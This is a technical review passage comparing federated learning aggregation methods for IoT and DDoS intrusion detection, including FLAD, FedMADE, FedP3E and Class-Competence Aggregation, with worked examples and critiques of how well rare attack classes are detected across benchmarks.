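As before, g_i is the client's gradient and η the step size. The control variate c_i estimates client i's usual gradient, and c is the average of these estimates over all clients. Subtracting c_i and adding c replaces the client's own direction with an approximation of the common one. At w = 0.9 in the example, the gradients are 1.8 for A and −1.8 for B, and their average is 0. With those values as control variates, both corrected gradients are zero and both clients stay at 0.9. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) defines the ideal correction as one that makes every client's corrected gradient zero at the shared optimum. In practice, the variates can start at zero, and the clients update them once per round.

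**FedALA** lets a client keep part of its own previous model. The client overwrites the lower layers with the global parameters and mixes the top layer:

start of round = own + θ × (global − own)

Each parameter in that layer has its own θ, which the client learns from its data. If a client's own parameter is 0.2, the global one is 0.6, and θ is 0.25, then local training starts from 0.3.

### DAFL and FedSBS

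The remaining three methods, all designed for intrusion detection, change which clients contribute. In **DAFL**, every client trains in every round but sends its model back only if its local accuracy is at least 75%. The server then weights the models by sample count and by e raised to the local accuracy. The accuracy factor has little effect, because a client with perfect accuracy gets only 28% more weight than one at the threshold with the same number of samples. The threshold matters much more because it can exclude the client that most needs the others to learn its attack.

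**FedSBS** selects clients partly at random and partly by a score:

I_i = −ln L(global) + φ_i ln L(local)

L is the loss, the error that training minimises, of the global or local model on client i's data, and φ_i depends on the balance of classes. When the data is half attacks and half benign traffic, φ_i is 0 whenever the local loss is below 1. If the code follows the printed formula, the score is then highest for clients where the global model already has a low loss, which are the ones that need help least. FedSBS also limits how often the server picks the same client and carries over part of the previous round's update. In practice the selection was close to random, and each client trained in 43% to 49% of rounds.

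### How FLAD assigns training

**FLAD** uses the global model's score on each client to decide who trains next and for how long. Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa describe these steps:

1. All clients train in the first round, with the maximum amount of work.
2. The server takes the plain mean of all clients' latest models. Each of 13 clients has a weight of 1/13, or 7.7%, whatever its size. Clients that did not train in the last round still count, through their older models.
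3. The server sends the new global model to every client. Each client computes the model's F1 on its own validation data and returns only that score.
4. The server selects the clients whose F1 is no higher than the mean.
5. Among those selected, the server computes σ = (F1_max − F1_i) / (F1_max − F1_min) for each client. A client makes 1 + 4σ passes through its data, with 10 + 990σ steps per pass.
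6. Training stops after 25 rounds without an improvement in the mean F1, and the server distributes the best model so far.

Suppose the selected clients have F1 scores of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.80, which give σ values of 1, ⅓ and 0. The weakest client makes five passes of up to 1,000 steps, the middle one makes two or three passes of 340 steps, and the strongest makes one pass of 10 steps.

This greatly reduces the effect of dataset size. The WebDDoS client can take up to 1,615 steps in a round (five passes, one flow at a time) instead of 7, and the HOIC client takes at most 5,000 instead of nearly 30,000. The stopping rule also counts every client equally. The server needs no attack traffic of its own for testing, which is useful when only one client has seen a new attack.

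### Scores by attack type

The scores are F1 on each client's test data, averaged over ten runs. The clients appear in order of size.

| Client | FedAvg | FedProx | SCAFFOLD | FedALA | DAFL | FedSBS | FLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebDDoS | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| LDAP | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Portmap | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
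| DNS | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| UDPLag | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| NTP | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| SNMP | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| SSDP | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Syn flood | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| TFTP | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
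| UDP flood | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| NetBIOS | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| MSSQL | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Mean | 0.897 | 0.815 | 0.893 | 0.814 | 0.855 | 0.877 | 0.984 |

Only FLAD detects WebDDoS. None of the other five new methods beats FedAvg even on the unweighted mean. Weighting the average by test-set size would put DAFL ahead of FedAvg, about 0.97 to about 0.94, even though DAFL fails on both TCP attacks. This is because DAFL does better on the two largest clients, which have three quarters of the data.

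WebDDoS is both small and unusual, and small size alone does not explain the failures. LDAP has only twice as much data as WebDDoS, yet every method scores at least 0.95 on it. LDAP resembles the other UDP attacks, so the model can learn much of what it needs to detect it from larger clients. Syn flood has far more data but little in common with the UDP attacks, and three methods fail on it.

DAFL excluded the WebDDoS client from nearly all aggregation. That client exchanged 3.03 MB per run, compared with about 5.76 MB for most others, so it received every global model but almost never sent one back. DAFL's poor score on Syn flood may instead come from that client's low weight, which stays near 3% because nearly all clients contribute in every round. Under FedAvg, the largest client sits out more than half of the rounds, and Syn flood counts for more in those rounds.

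FedProx scores below FedAvg on nine of the 13 clients. The researchers took λ = 1 and the other settings from the original papers. A weaker penalty might work better here, since λ = 1 also restricts clients whose attack requires the largest change to the model. Belarbi and colleagues found that FedProx outperformed FedAvg on TON_IoT. FedALA's low mean is partly due to how the researchers tested it. The table shows the score of the average of the clients' mixed models, but in real use each client would run its own mixed model, and those models did well on local data.

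The revision gives more direct evidence of where detection fails. With FedAvg and most of the other methods, the local models detected WebDDoS, LDAP and LOIC reasonably well before the server combined the models. The combined model did worse, so averaging lost much of what the clients had learned about these attacks.

FLAD's mean score is 0.087 higher than FedAvg's, and about four fifths of that gap comes from the WebDDoS client. That client has only about 40 test flows, so FLAD's score of 0.93 there is uncertain, but it is clearly better than FedAvg's 0.00 over ten runs. Yet missing about 20 attacks among some 330,000 test flows would lower pooled accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points.

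### Communication and training time

| Method | Average share of rounds a client trains | Data exchanged, all clients | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 46% | 34.6 MB | 8.3 min |
| FedProx | 46% | 34.6 MB | 8.9 min |
| SCAFFOLD | 46% | 60.3 MB | 8.7 min |
| FedALA | 46% | 34.6 MB | 12.7 min |
| DAFL | 100% | 72.0 MB | 13.0 min |
| FedSBS | 46% | 72.1 MB | 11.3 min |
| FLAD | 39% | 52.2 MB | 15.3 min |

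These figures are also from the 13-client version. SCAFFOLD sends control variates along with the models, and FLAD sends every new global model to all clients for scoring. The amounts of data are small, but they would grow with the size of the model. FLAD concentrated training on clients with low scores. The WebDDoS client trained in 68% of rounds and the Syn flood client in 54%, compared with 17% for the UDPLag client.

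FLAD was the slowest method in this version because it gave some clients very long training sessions, but in the revision it shortened the whole process by selecting several of the largest clients less often. Local work took only about 9% of FLAD's running time there, compared with roughly 60% for the other methods. Most of the rest was overhead from the Flower software. An earlier paper, *Resource-Efficient Federated Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Doriguzzi-Corin, Cretti and Siracusa, 2024), also found that FLAD converged faster than FedAvg. FLAD's speed seems to depend heavily on the implementation and on the largest clients.

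### The original FLAD results

The benchmark takes its split from the 2022 FLAD preprint, which has the same lead author, Doriguzzi-Corin. In the preprint's first experiment, FLAD reached a mean validation F1 of 0.960 in 59 rounds and 473 seconds. FedAvg reached a higher mean, 0.972, but took 675 rounds and about five hours. With 13 clients, a mean of 0.972 requires an F1 of at least 0.63 on WebDDoS, the smallest client's attack, so FedAvg can learn that attack if it has enough time.

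This explains an apparent disagreement with the benchmark, where FedAvg scores 0.00 on WebDDoS. The benchmark ran FLAD first and stopped every other method after the same number of rounds, at most 133 in any run. It therefore shows only that FedAvg is too slow to learn WebDDoS within that limit. Speed matters to an operator facing a new attack, but this stopping rule favours FLAD.

In a second experiment, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa started with two clients and added the other attacks one at a time. At each stage, training stopped after 25 rounds without progress. They repeated this with ten different orders of attacks and measured recall on the final test data:

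| Attack | FLAD | FedAvg, 1 local pass | FedAvg, 5 local passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebDDoS | 0.914 | 0.073 | 0.636 |
| Syn flood | 0.987 | 0.276 | 0.324 |
| DNS | 0.987 | 0.780 | 0.785 |
| MSSQL | 0.998 | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Global | 0.998 | 0.944 | 0.956 |

With one local pass, FedAvg caught 94% of attacks overall but only 7% of those on the WebDDoS client. Five passes raised that client's detection rate to 64%, although longer local training also allows more drift. The extra training apparently mattered more than the drift for this client, which takes only seven steps per pass.

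The preprint also tested which parts of FLAD are necessary. When clients trained for one pass with a fixed batch size of 50, as in FedAvg, but were still selected by FLAD's method, the mean F1 across the stages was 0.981, compared with 0.985 for full FLAD and 0.832 for FedAvg. Adjusting the amount of training therefore explains little of the gain in accuracy, though adjusting the number of steps saved a lot of time. The gain must come mainly from selecting poorly served clients, from the plain mean, or from both. Testing FedAvg with a plain mean would help separate the two, but the benchmark does not include it. If it worked nearly as well as FLAD, operators could protect small clients by changing only how they average the models, without collecting scores.

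### SCAFFOLD on three clients

*Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving IoT Intrusion Detection under Extreme Non-IID Conditions* (Riyadi and Dewi, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about SCAFFOLD. It compares SCAFFOLD with FedAvg and with two algorithms that adapt the server's updates to each parameter, FedYogi and AdaFedAdam. The dataset, RT-IoT2022, has 123,117 flows in 12 classes, divided among three clients.

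A random draw from a Dirichlet distribution set each client's share of each class. The distribution's parameter α controls the skew. With α = 0.01, nearly all of a class usually goes to one client, although every client received at least seven flows of each class. Client 1 has 104,160 flows, 91% of them from a SYN flood. Client 2 has 3,054 flows, almost all from two kinds of network scan. Client 3 has 15,903 flows, about half from ARP poisoning, which redirects traffic on a local network, and about half labelled Thing_Speak.

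| Method | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 100 | F1, round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local models | 0.330 | 0.343 | 0.302 |
| FedAvg | 0.403 | 0.696 | 0.664 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.745 |
| FedYogi | 0.121 | 0.064 | 0.084 |
| AdaFedAdam | 0.061 | 0.207 | 0.147 |
| Always naming the SYN flood | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.668 |

The last row is calculated from the class counts, using weighted F1. SCAFFOLD is only three points more accurate than this rule, and FedAvg is less accurate. SCAFFOLD's AUC of 0.94 suggests it learned something about the other classes. But Riyadi and Dewi don't report the global model's scores by client or class. Because client 1 has 84.6% of the flows, a model could reach 0.798 on a pooled test set while misclassifying everything at clients 2 and 3.

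The local models probably scored low because they were given such a pooled test. If each of the three recognised only its own client's flows, their accuracies would be about 0.846, 0.025 and 0.129, with a mean of 0.333, and the reported values are 0.330 to 0.343. These models may have worked well on their own clients' traffic, although Riyadi and Dewi conclude that federated training beats training alone.

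SCAFFOLD's early lead is also odd. If its control variates start at zero, its first round is the same as FedAvg's, yet its accuracy after round 1 is twice FedAvg's and does not improve over the next 99 rounds. The study's pseudo-code could partly explain this. Riyadi and Dewi used ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the rest, repeating this ten times with a different tenth held out each time. The pseudo-code passes the global model from one fold to the next without resetting it, so "round 1" could include up to ten rounds of averaging. The model would also have already trained on many of the flows later used to test it.

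Differences between the tests could explain why SCAFFOLD leads here but only matches FedAvg in the DDoS benchmark. Riyadi and Dewi's three clients all train in every round, which keeps the control variates current, whereas only about half of the benchmark's clients train in each round. Riyadi and Dewi's scores also depend mostly on client 1, while the benchmark's mean gives WebDDoS and MSSQL equal weight. Both studies weight the returned models by sample count.

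FedYogi's collapse contrasts with Belarbi and colleagues' finding that it beat FedAvg on TON_IoT. Riyadi and Dewi blame unstable estimates of the size of past updates, but their printed formula for FedYogi includes no such estimates. It divides each parameter's average change by roughly the absolute value of that change, so almost every parameter moves by the same amount in every round, however small the average change is. If the code does the same, the model could hardly converge, and the result would be weak evidence about FedYogi itself.

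## Attacks that reach only three or five of 63 devices

In Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues' benchmark, each client had its own type of DDoS attack. But in a home or office, most IoT devices face the same floods and scans, and only a few run software that exposes them to rarer attacks. *FedMADE* (Sun, Sharma and colleagues, August 2024) tested this case with 63 clients. A detector trained with FedAvg separated attacks from normal traffic with about 99.3% accuracy. But when detectors also had to classify the type of attack, those trained with FedAvg, FedProx and SCAFFOLD classified at most 13.8% of web-based or brute-force attacks correctly.

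### The victims in CICIoT2023

The data come from *CICIoT2023*, for which Neto, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) ran 33 kinds of attack on a network of 105 real devices in a lab at the University of New Brunswick. They aimed each attack at every device it could affect. Floods can hit anything with a network connection, but web-based attacks such as SQL injection need a web application. Five of the six web attacks used Damn Vulnerable Web Application, a deliberately insecure practice site, so the targets were probably machines set up for the purpose, not ordinary cameras or plugs.

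| Class | Samples | Share | Clients with samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS | 33,984,560 | 72.79% | 63 |
| DoS (flood from one machine) | 8,090,738 | 17.33% | 54 |
| Mirai botnet | 2,634,124 | 5.64% | 61 |
| Normal traffic | 1,098,195 | 2.35% | 63 |
| Spoofing | 486,504 | 1.04% | 58 |
| Reconnaissance (scans) | 354,565 | 0.76% | 63 |
| Web-based | 24,829 | 0.05% | 3 |
| Brute force (password guessing) | 13,064 | 0.03% | 5 |

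A recount in *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) nearly doubles the number of scans but gives the same figures for the two rare attacks.

Each sample holds feature values averaged over a window of packets. Neto and colleagues used windows of 100 packets for DDoS, DoS and Mirai traffic and 10 packets for everything else. Using different window sizes makes the classes less unequal in size. Web and brute-force attacks are 0.08% of samples but only about 0.008% of packets. It also makes the task artificially easy, because averages over 100 packets vary less than averages over 10, so a model could recognise floods partly by their smoothness. A detector in use would not have this clue, because it would have to choose a window before knowing what the traffic is.

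The published feature tables contain no device addresses, so Sun and colleagues divided each attack's samples among its listed victims. A client representing a camera may therefore hold traffic recorded from a speaker, which gives the experiment realistic label skew but little of the feature shift between real devices. If the shares were equal, a typical client had about 740,000 samples, and each of the three web-attack victims had about 8,300 web-attack samples, roughly 1% of its data. Together, those three clients had about 5% of the weight in FedAvg.

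### Detecting an attack and naming it

Sun and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a simpler fully connected one. When all clients took part in every round, FedAvg's binary accuracy was 99.31% for the first and 99.12% for the second. Even a detector that flagged everything would reach 97.65%, and missing every web and brute-force attack would lower accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points.

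The multiclass detector has seven classes, with DoS and DDoS merged. With FedAvg, FedProx and SCAFFOLD, it correctly classified between 0% and 13.8% of the samples of each rare attack. A misclassified attack can still raise an alarm, for example when a web attack is labelled as a scan. Neto and colleagues' own neural network, trained on pooled data, correctly classified 207 of the 5,433 web attack samples in its test set and labelled 1,976 as normal. It labelled nearly all the rest as scans or spoofing, so about 64% of the web attack samples would have raised some alarm.

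Sun and colleagues report scores by attack type, not by device, so any harm to particular devices has to be inferred. The inference is safe for web attacks, because their score is zero and they all occur on three devices, so the model correctly identifies none of them on any of the three. Its accuracy on each of these devices could still be about 99%, since web attacks are only about 1% of their samples. Even reporting the worst client's accuracy would not reveal this failure. Finding it requires measuring recall for each attack on each client.

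### The same failure with pooled data

Sun and colleagues blame the uneven spread of attacks across devices, which dilutes knowledge of the rare ones when FedAvg combines the models. But they did not train a centralised baseline, and Neto and colleagues' results suggest that averaging is not the whole cause. Their neural network trained on pooled data correctly classified only 3.8% of web attacks and 14.7% of brute-force attacks, about as poor a result as the federated models'. Their random forest, which combines many decision trees, correctly classified 4.2% and 5.7%.

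The summary table in *CICIoT2023* obscures this. It gives both eight-class models an average recall of about 0.91 and a precision of about 0.7, but the counts of right and wrong labels imply roughly the reverse. Neto and colleagues probably swapped the two columns.

A random forest trained on pooled data in *LLM-based Multi-class Attack Analysis and Mitigation Framework in IoT/IIoT Networks* (2025) did better, reaching 59% recall on brute force, also with 2,983 test samples of that attack. The choice of model and training procedure evidently matters a great deal. Isolating the effect of federation would require training the same networks on the pooled data with the same preprocessing.

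FedAvg can also help with locally rare attacks. In *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a study of intrusion detection for oilfield networks, FedAvg reached a macro F1 of 0.706, compared with 0.536 for sites training alone and 0.716 for centralised training. Recall on password attacks was 0.38 at one representative site training alone and 0.61 with FedAvg. Averaging may work better when many sites each have a few examples of an attack than when three sites have all of them.

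### Forgetting when the victims are absent

IoT devices are not always available for training, so Sun and colleagues also ran experiments in which the server drew 31 of the 63 clients at random in each round. That leaves out 32 clients. The first web victim is among them with probability 32/63. If it is, 31 of the remaining 62 clients are also left out, and so on:

P(all three absent) = 32/63 × 31/62 × 30/61 ≈ 0.125

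About one round in eight includes no client with web attacks. Another 39% of rounds include only one, which has about a thirty-first of the weight. Only 2.9% of rounds include none of the five brute-force victims.

Sun and colleagues found that accuracy on web attacks could fall to zero in rounds without the web victims. The other clients have no examples of these attacks, so their local training can overwrite what the global model had learned about them. *Flashback* (Aljahdali, Abdelmoniem and colleagues, 2024) calls this **local forgetting** and distinguishes it from **aggregation forgetting**, in which some client models still have the knowledge but averaging loses it. Aggregation forgetting can occur when a round includes one web victim but the other clients' updates outweigh its own.

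They measure the combined loss from one round to the next by counting only the classes that get worse:

F_t = −(1/C) Σ min(0, A_t^c − A_(t−1)^c)

C is the number of classes, and A_t^c is the accuracy on class c after round t. Suppose accuracy on web attacks drops from 60% to 0% while accuracy on scans rises by five points. With seven classes, F_t is 0.6/7, or 0.086. Pooled accuracy on CICIoT2023 would rise slightly, because scans are 14 times as common as web attacks.

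Random draws may also understate how long the victims would be absent in a real deployment. If the three victims share a power supply or a daily schedule, they could be absent together for many rounds. *FlexFed* (2025), which studies human activity recognition on phones and similar devices, found that differences in how often clients participate considerably affected forgetting.

Sun and colleagues deal with forgetting by testing every global model on a validation set and deploying the best one. This works only if rare attacks have enough weight in the validation score. If the set keeps the natural class proportions, a 60-point drop in accuracy on web attacks would lower overall validation accuracy by 0.03 points, and the server could easily select a model that had forgotten them.

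Aljahdali and colleagues instead try to prevent this forgetting with distillation, which trains a model to reproduce another model's outputs as well as the correct labels. During local training, the old global model is the teacher, and its outputs get more weight for classes that are scarce in the client's own data. The server then distills again on a small public dataset, using the returned models as additional teachers. This reduced forgetting in image recognition, but it requires public data and a record of each client's class counts.

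### How FedMADE weights the clients

FedMADE leaves local training alone and replaces the sample-count weights in FedAvg. The server holds ten labelled samples of each class and performs four steps in each round:

1. It runs every returned model on these samples and builds a class probability matrix. Each row is the average output for the samples of one true class. A perfect model would give the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
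2. It groups models with similar matrices using DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups without needing to know their number in advance. It then averages the matrices in each group.
3. It finds a non-negative weight α_k for each group that minimises ‖Σ α_k P_k − I‖, where P_k is the group's average matrix and I is the identity matrix.
4. It divides each group's weight equally among its members, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and averages the models.

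A simplified example with two classes, normal traffic and web attacks, shows the effect. Suppose 60 clients call everything normal, while the three web victims are right 80% of the time on both classes:

| | Normal → normal | Normal → web | Web → normal | Web → web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 other clients | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 web victims | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With weights proportional to the number of clients, the combined matrix would be 1.36 from the identity. Giving all the weight to the three clients hit by web attacks reduces the distance to 0.4, the lowest of any split. FedMADE would therefore give the other 60 clients no weight in that round. The resulting model would recognise web attacks but misclassify a fifth of normal traffic.

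The fit is only a proxy for the quality of the new model. A weighted sum of matrices describes the result of averaging the models' predictions, but the server averages their parameters, which can produce a model that behaves differently. DBSCAN also normally treats isolated points as noise, so if only one web victim takes part, the software must keep it as its own group or lose the only model trained on web attacks. If no web victim takes part, no choice of weights can supply the missing knowledge of web attacks.

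Datta and Imtiaz point out that FedMADE is also limited by giving each client one weight for its entire model, even though a client may be the best source for one attack and a poor source for others.

### FedMADE's results and costs

With every client taking part, FedMADE correctly named many more of the rare attacks than the other methods:

| Attack | Convolutional network | Fully connected network |
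|---|---|---|
| Web-based | 58.5% | 69.5% |
| Brute force | 51.4% | 47.1% |

When half the clients took part in each round, its best score on a rare attack was 71.07%. FedProx and SCAFFOLD did not improve on FedAvg for rare attacks, and they did much worse than FedMADE on scans and spoofing.

FedMADE was slightly less accurate on normal traffic and scans. Sun and colleagues call the loss acceptable, but a drop of one percentage point on normal traffic would add about 2,200 false alarms in a test set with about 5,000 web attacks. Most networks have a far higher share of normal traffic than the 2.35% in this dataset.

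FedMADE showed no clear benefit for binary detection, so an operator who only needs to know whether traffic is an attack has little reason to switch to it. With the convolutional network and full participation, recall fell from 99.47% to 99.31%. The detector missed roughly 15,000 more attack samples, about twice the number of web and brute-force samples in the whole test set, but it also raised fewer false alarms.

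The extra computation is small and runs entirely on the server. A round with 31 clients took 112.5 seconds, 4.7% longer than FedAvg's 107.5. SCAFFOLD took 50% longer than FedAvg and put its extra work on the devices.

The labelled samples may be harder to provide. If only three devices have met an attack, one of them must share some traffic or someone must reproduce the attack in a lab. Only ten samples per class are needed, and Sun and colleagues argue that any operator would need a validation set anyway. But ten is few for a class that combines six different attacks. File-upload attacks are 5% of the web samples, so ten random samples would include none about 60% of the time. The server could then give a high weight to a model that cannot recognise file-upload attacks.

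### Oversampling on the device

All these results already include a common remedy for rare classes. Sun and colleagues used SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique, to quadruple the web and brute-force samples and double those of normal traffic, scans and spoofing. SMOTE takes a real sample x_a, picks a similar sample x_b of the same class, and creates a new one at a random point between them:

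x_new = x_a + λ(x_b − x_a), with λ between 0 and 1

If two password-guessing samples have rates of 10 and 14 packets per second and λ is 0.25, the new sample has a rate of 11. The same λ applies to every other feature.

On a web victim, quadrupling the web-attack examples raises their share of the training data from about 1% to about 4%. The victim's local model may learn them better, but the client's weight in FedAvg hardly changes. The other 60 clients have no web-attack examples to multiply, so they go on training the shared model without any. Datta and Imtiaz note that resampling can correct an imbalance within a client but cannot create examples of a class the client has never had.

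### Sharing summaries of each class

A client without examples of an attack could instead receive artificial ones based on other clients' data. *FedP3E* (Darwish, Abdelsalam and colleagues, July 2025) tested this on N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from nine devices infected with the malware families Mirai and Gafgyt. The test had three clients, each representing a site with three devices, and three traffic classes (normal, Gafgyt and Mirai).

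If mean accuracy over the first five rounds is below 97%, the clients exchange summaries once:

1. Each client fits a Gaussian mixture to each of its classes, which describes the samples as a few overlapping bell-shaped clusters. The centres of the clusters are the class's prototypes.
2. The client adds random noise to the prototypes and sends them to the server.
3. The server merges similar prototypes and sends the result, about four per class, to every client.
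4. Each client applies SMOTE to pairs of prototypes and adds the synthetic samples to its training data.

The rest of training is ordinary FedAvg. The table shows accuracy after 20 rounds, with the best of three settings for FedProx:

| Client data | FedAvg | FedProx | FedP3E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar class mix | 99.74% | 98.90% | 99.71% |
| Light skew | 93.79% | 96.10% | 99.57% |
| Moderate skew | 91.96% | 94.02% | 99.40% |
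| One class per client | 49.39% | 49.39% | 95.11% |

Under light skew, accuracy jumped from 93.3% to 99.5% in the round after the exchange, which is good evidence that the prototypes helped.

There is more reason to doubt the 95.11% in the last row. In that experiment, client 1 has only normal traffic (4.89% of all samples), client 2 only Gafgyt (45.74%) and client 3 only Mirai (49.37%). FedAvg's score is almost exactly what a detector would get by labelling everything Mirai. FedP3E's score equals the combined share of the two malware families, so a detector could match it by classifying all malware correctly and mistaking every normal sample for malware.

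This is an inference from the totals, and a few scattered errors could add up to the same number. The precision, recall and F1 that Darwish and colleagues report are nearly identical to accuracy in every row, so they don't show which explanation is right. But a complete failure at client 1 is plausible, because FedP3E still weights clients by sample count and client 1 has less than 5% of the samples.

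Preprocessing could add to the problem. Each client rescales its features using only its own data, as in Belarbi and colleagues' experiments, so the same prototype corresponds to different raw feature values at different clients.

The synthetic samples are also much less varied than real traffic. Each class has four prototypes, and every synthetic sample lies on one of the six straight lines that connect them. This may be enough to separate two malware families from normal traffic, but web attacks that resemble scans and normal browsing are harder to separate. Darwish and colleagues did not test a federation in which three clients out of dozens hold a rare class.

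The exchange adds only about 5% to the data a client sends and receives in one ordinary round. Total training time rose by 50% to 63% in the three skewed settings.

The prototypes reveal more about a client than its sample counts do. They show which classes it has, and therefore whether malware has infected it, along with the typical packet sizes and timing of its normal traffic. An average over thousands of samples reveals little about any one of them, but the centre of a small cluster can be close to an individual record. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on features that run from 0 to 1. Darwish and colleagues chose this level by experiment and did not test whether an attacker could reconstruct traffic from the prototypes.

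Adding more noise to model updates would protect clients better, but it might hurt the detection of rare attacks most. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) examines such noise together with robust aggregation, which guards against malicious clients by reducing the influence of unusual updates. The combination harmed detection disproportionately for rare attacks. When only three of 63 clients are victims of web attacks, an honest update from one of them may look unusual because of the same rare attack data that makes it valuable.

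## An attack type recorded by a single sensor

In Sun and colleagues' federation, three of 63 devices had examples of web attacks. Datta and Imtiaz tested a more extreme case, in which one of five clients had 98.8% of the LDAP samples. For binary detection, the federated macro F1 was only 0.28 points below the centralised baseline. But when the detector also had to identify the attack type, FedAvg's F1 on LDAP was 0% in all three training runs, and its macro F1 was 42.5 points below the baseline. Datta and Imtiaz attribute this failure to FedAvg's averaging of the network's output layer.

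### The five clients

Each client represents a sensor at a different point in a network, such as one beside an LDAP directory server. These are the training samples:

| Client | Normal | LDAP | MSSQL | Syn | UDP | FedAvg weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDAP | 4,585 | 1,884 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.8% |
| MSSQL | 2,574 | 22 | 8,378 | 0 | 0 | 18.3% |
| Syn | 5,765 | 0 | 0 | 9,234 | 0 | 25.0% |
| UDP | 2,391 | 0 | 122 | 0 | 12,486 | 25.0% |
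| UDPLag | 3,748 | 0 | 0 | 5,538 | 3,298 | 21.0% |

MSSQL, which abuses database servers, is almost as concentrated as LDAP, with 98.6% of its samples at one client. FedAvg's F1 on MSSQL was only 10%, and this attack accounts for 16.8 points of the 42.5-point gap, compared with 17.3 for LDAP. The clients share one feature scale, so inconsistent normalisation cannot have caused this gap, though it might have caused the one in Belarbi and colleagues' experiment.

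### How other traffic suppresses a class

The network's last hidden layer turns each flow into a list of 64 numbers, h. The output layer has one row of weights w_c for each class c and computes a score, s_c = w_c · h (plus a constant, left out here). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

For a flow whose true class is y, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y. Its gradient with respect to row w_c is (p_c − 1)h if c is the true class and p_c h if it is not. A training step of size η therefore changes the row as follows:

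- If the flow belongs to class c: w_c ← w_c + η(1 − p_c)h
- If it belongs to another class: w_c ← w_c − η p_c h

Since p_c is always above zero, training on a flow of another class lowers row c's score for that flow by η p_c ‖h‖². It also lowers row c's score for any flow with similar features. LDAP flows look much like other UDP-based attacks, so training on those attacks lowers the LDAP row's score for real LDAP flows.

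In *MAP*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) derived the same updates for image classifiers and trained one on eight of ten classes. The push on the two missing classes' rows was strong at first and almost zero once training had converged, because the classifier had by then learned to give those classes almost no probability (p_c). *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) reports that, in a five-client experiment, accuracy on classes a client lacked fell to almost zero after local training.

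A few samples of the class may not be enough to prevent this. According to *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration*, the row for a rare class r tends to move the wrong way when another class j outnumbers it by much more than

D = (1 − p_r on r's samples) × ‖h_r‖² / (p_r on j's samples × h_r · h_j)

Here h_r and h_j are the two classes' average features. Suppose an untrained model gives all five classes a probability of 0.2, and h_r · h_j is half of ‖h_r‖². Then D = 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.5) = 8. At the LDAP client, normal flows outnumber LDAP flows by 2.4 to 1, which is below 8, so its LDAP row learns LDAP. At the MSSQL client, other flows outnumber the 22 LDAP flows by almost 500 to 1, which is far above 8, so its LDAP row gets worse.

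The centralised model reaches an F1 of 86.7% on LDAP even though the ratio in the pooled data is about 30 to 1, so the push from other classes cannot explain the failure by itself. In centralised training, the push and the pull act on the same row. When the row gives real LDAP flows too low a score, 1 − p_c approaches 1 and the pull strengthens, while the push from other flows fades. In the federation, three clients have no LDAP flows to pull the row back, and clients train locally for hundreds of steps before the server averages the models.

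### Averaging the rows

The server gives the LDAP client's row a weight of 0.108 and the other four rows a combined weight of 0.892, so they outweigh it about eight to one. Suppose a typical LDAP flow scores 10 with the LDAP client's row and −2 with each of the others:

0.108 × 10 + 0.892 × (−2) = −0.70

The averaged row gives real LDAP flows a negative score, even though the LDAP client's own row classifies them easily. The client relearns the class in the next round, and averaging undoes it again. Datta and Imtiaz report an LDAP F1 of 0% after every round.

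The other clients' active push on the LDAP row matters more than the specialist's small weight, which alone would only slow learning. If the other clients returned the row unchanged and the specialist always trained it to the same target, each round would close 10.8% of the remaining distance, and 20 rounds would close 90%.

The example simplifies by treating h as constant. The server also averages the hidden layers, so the global model computes different features from the ones the LDAP client trained its output row on. If the global model's features no longer separate LDAP from other traffic, correcting the output row will not help.

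### Class-Competence Aggregation

Datta and Imtiaz propose Class-Competence Aggregation (CCA), which gives each client a separate weight for each class:

1. After local training, each client tests its own model on the 15% of its data that it keeps for validation. It reports an F1 for every class, with 0 for any class it has no examples of.
2. To reduce noise, each score is smoothed over rounds: 0.7 × the new F1 + 0.3 × the previous smoothed value, starting from 0.
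3. For each class, a client's weight is its smoothed F1 divided by the sum of all clients' smoothed F1 scores. If every score is 0, all clients get equal weight.
4. The server averages each output row with the weights for that class. It averages all other layers by sample count, as in FedAvg.

Suppose the smoothed LDAP scores are 0.86 at the LDAP client, 0.10 at the MSSQL client and 0 elsewhere. The weights are then 0.90 and 0.10, and the LDAP flow in the earlier example scores about 8.8 instead of −0.70. The extra communication is only five numbers per client per round, or about 3 kilobytes over the whole training run, compared with 1.44 gigabytes for the models.

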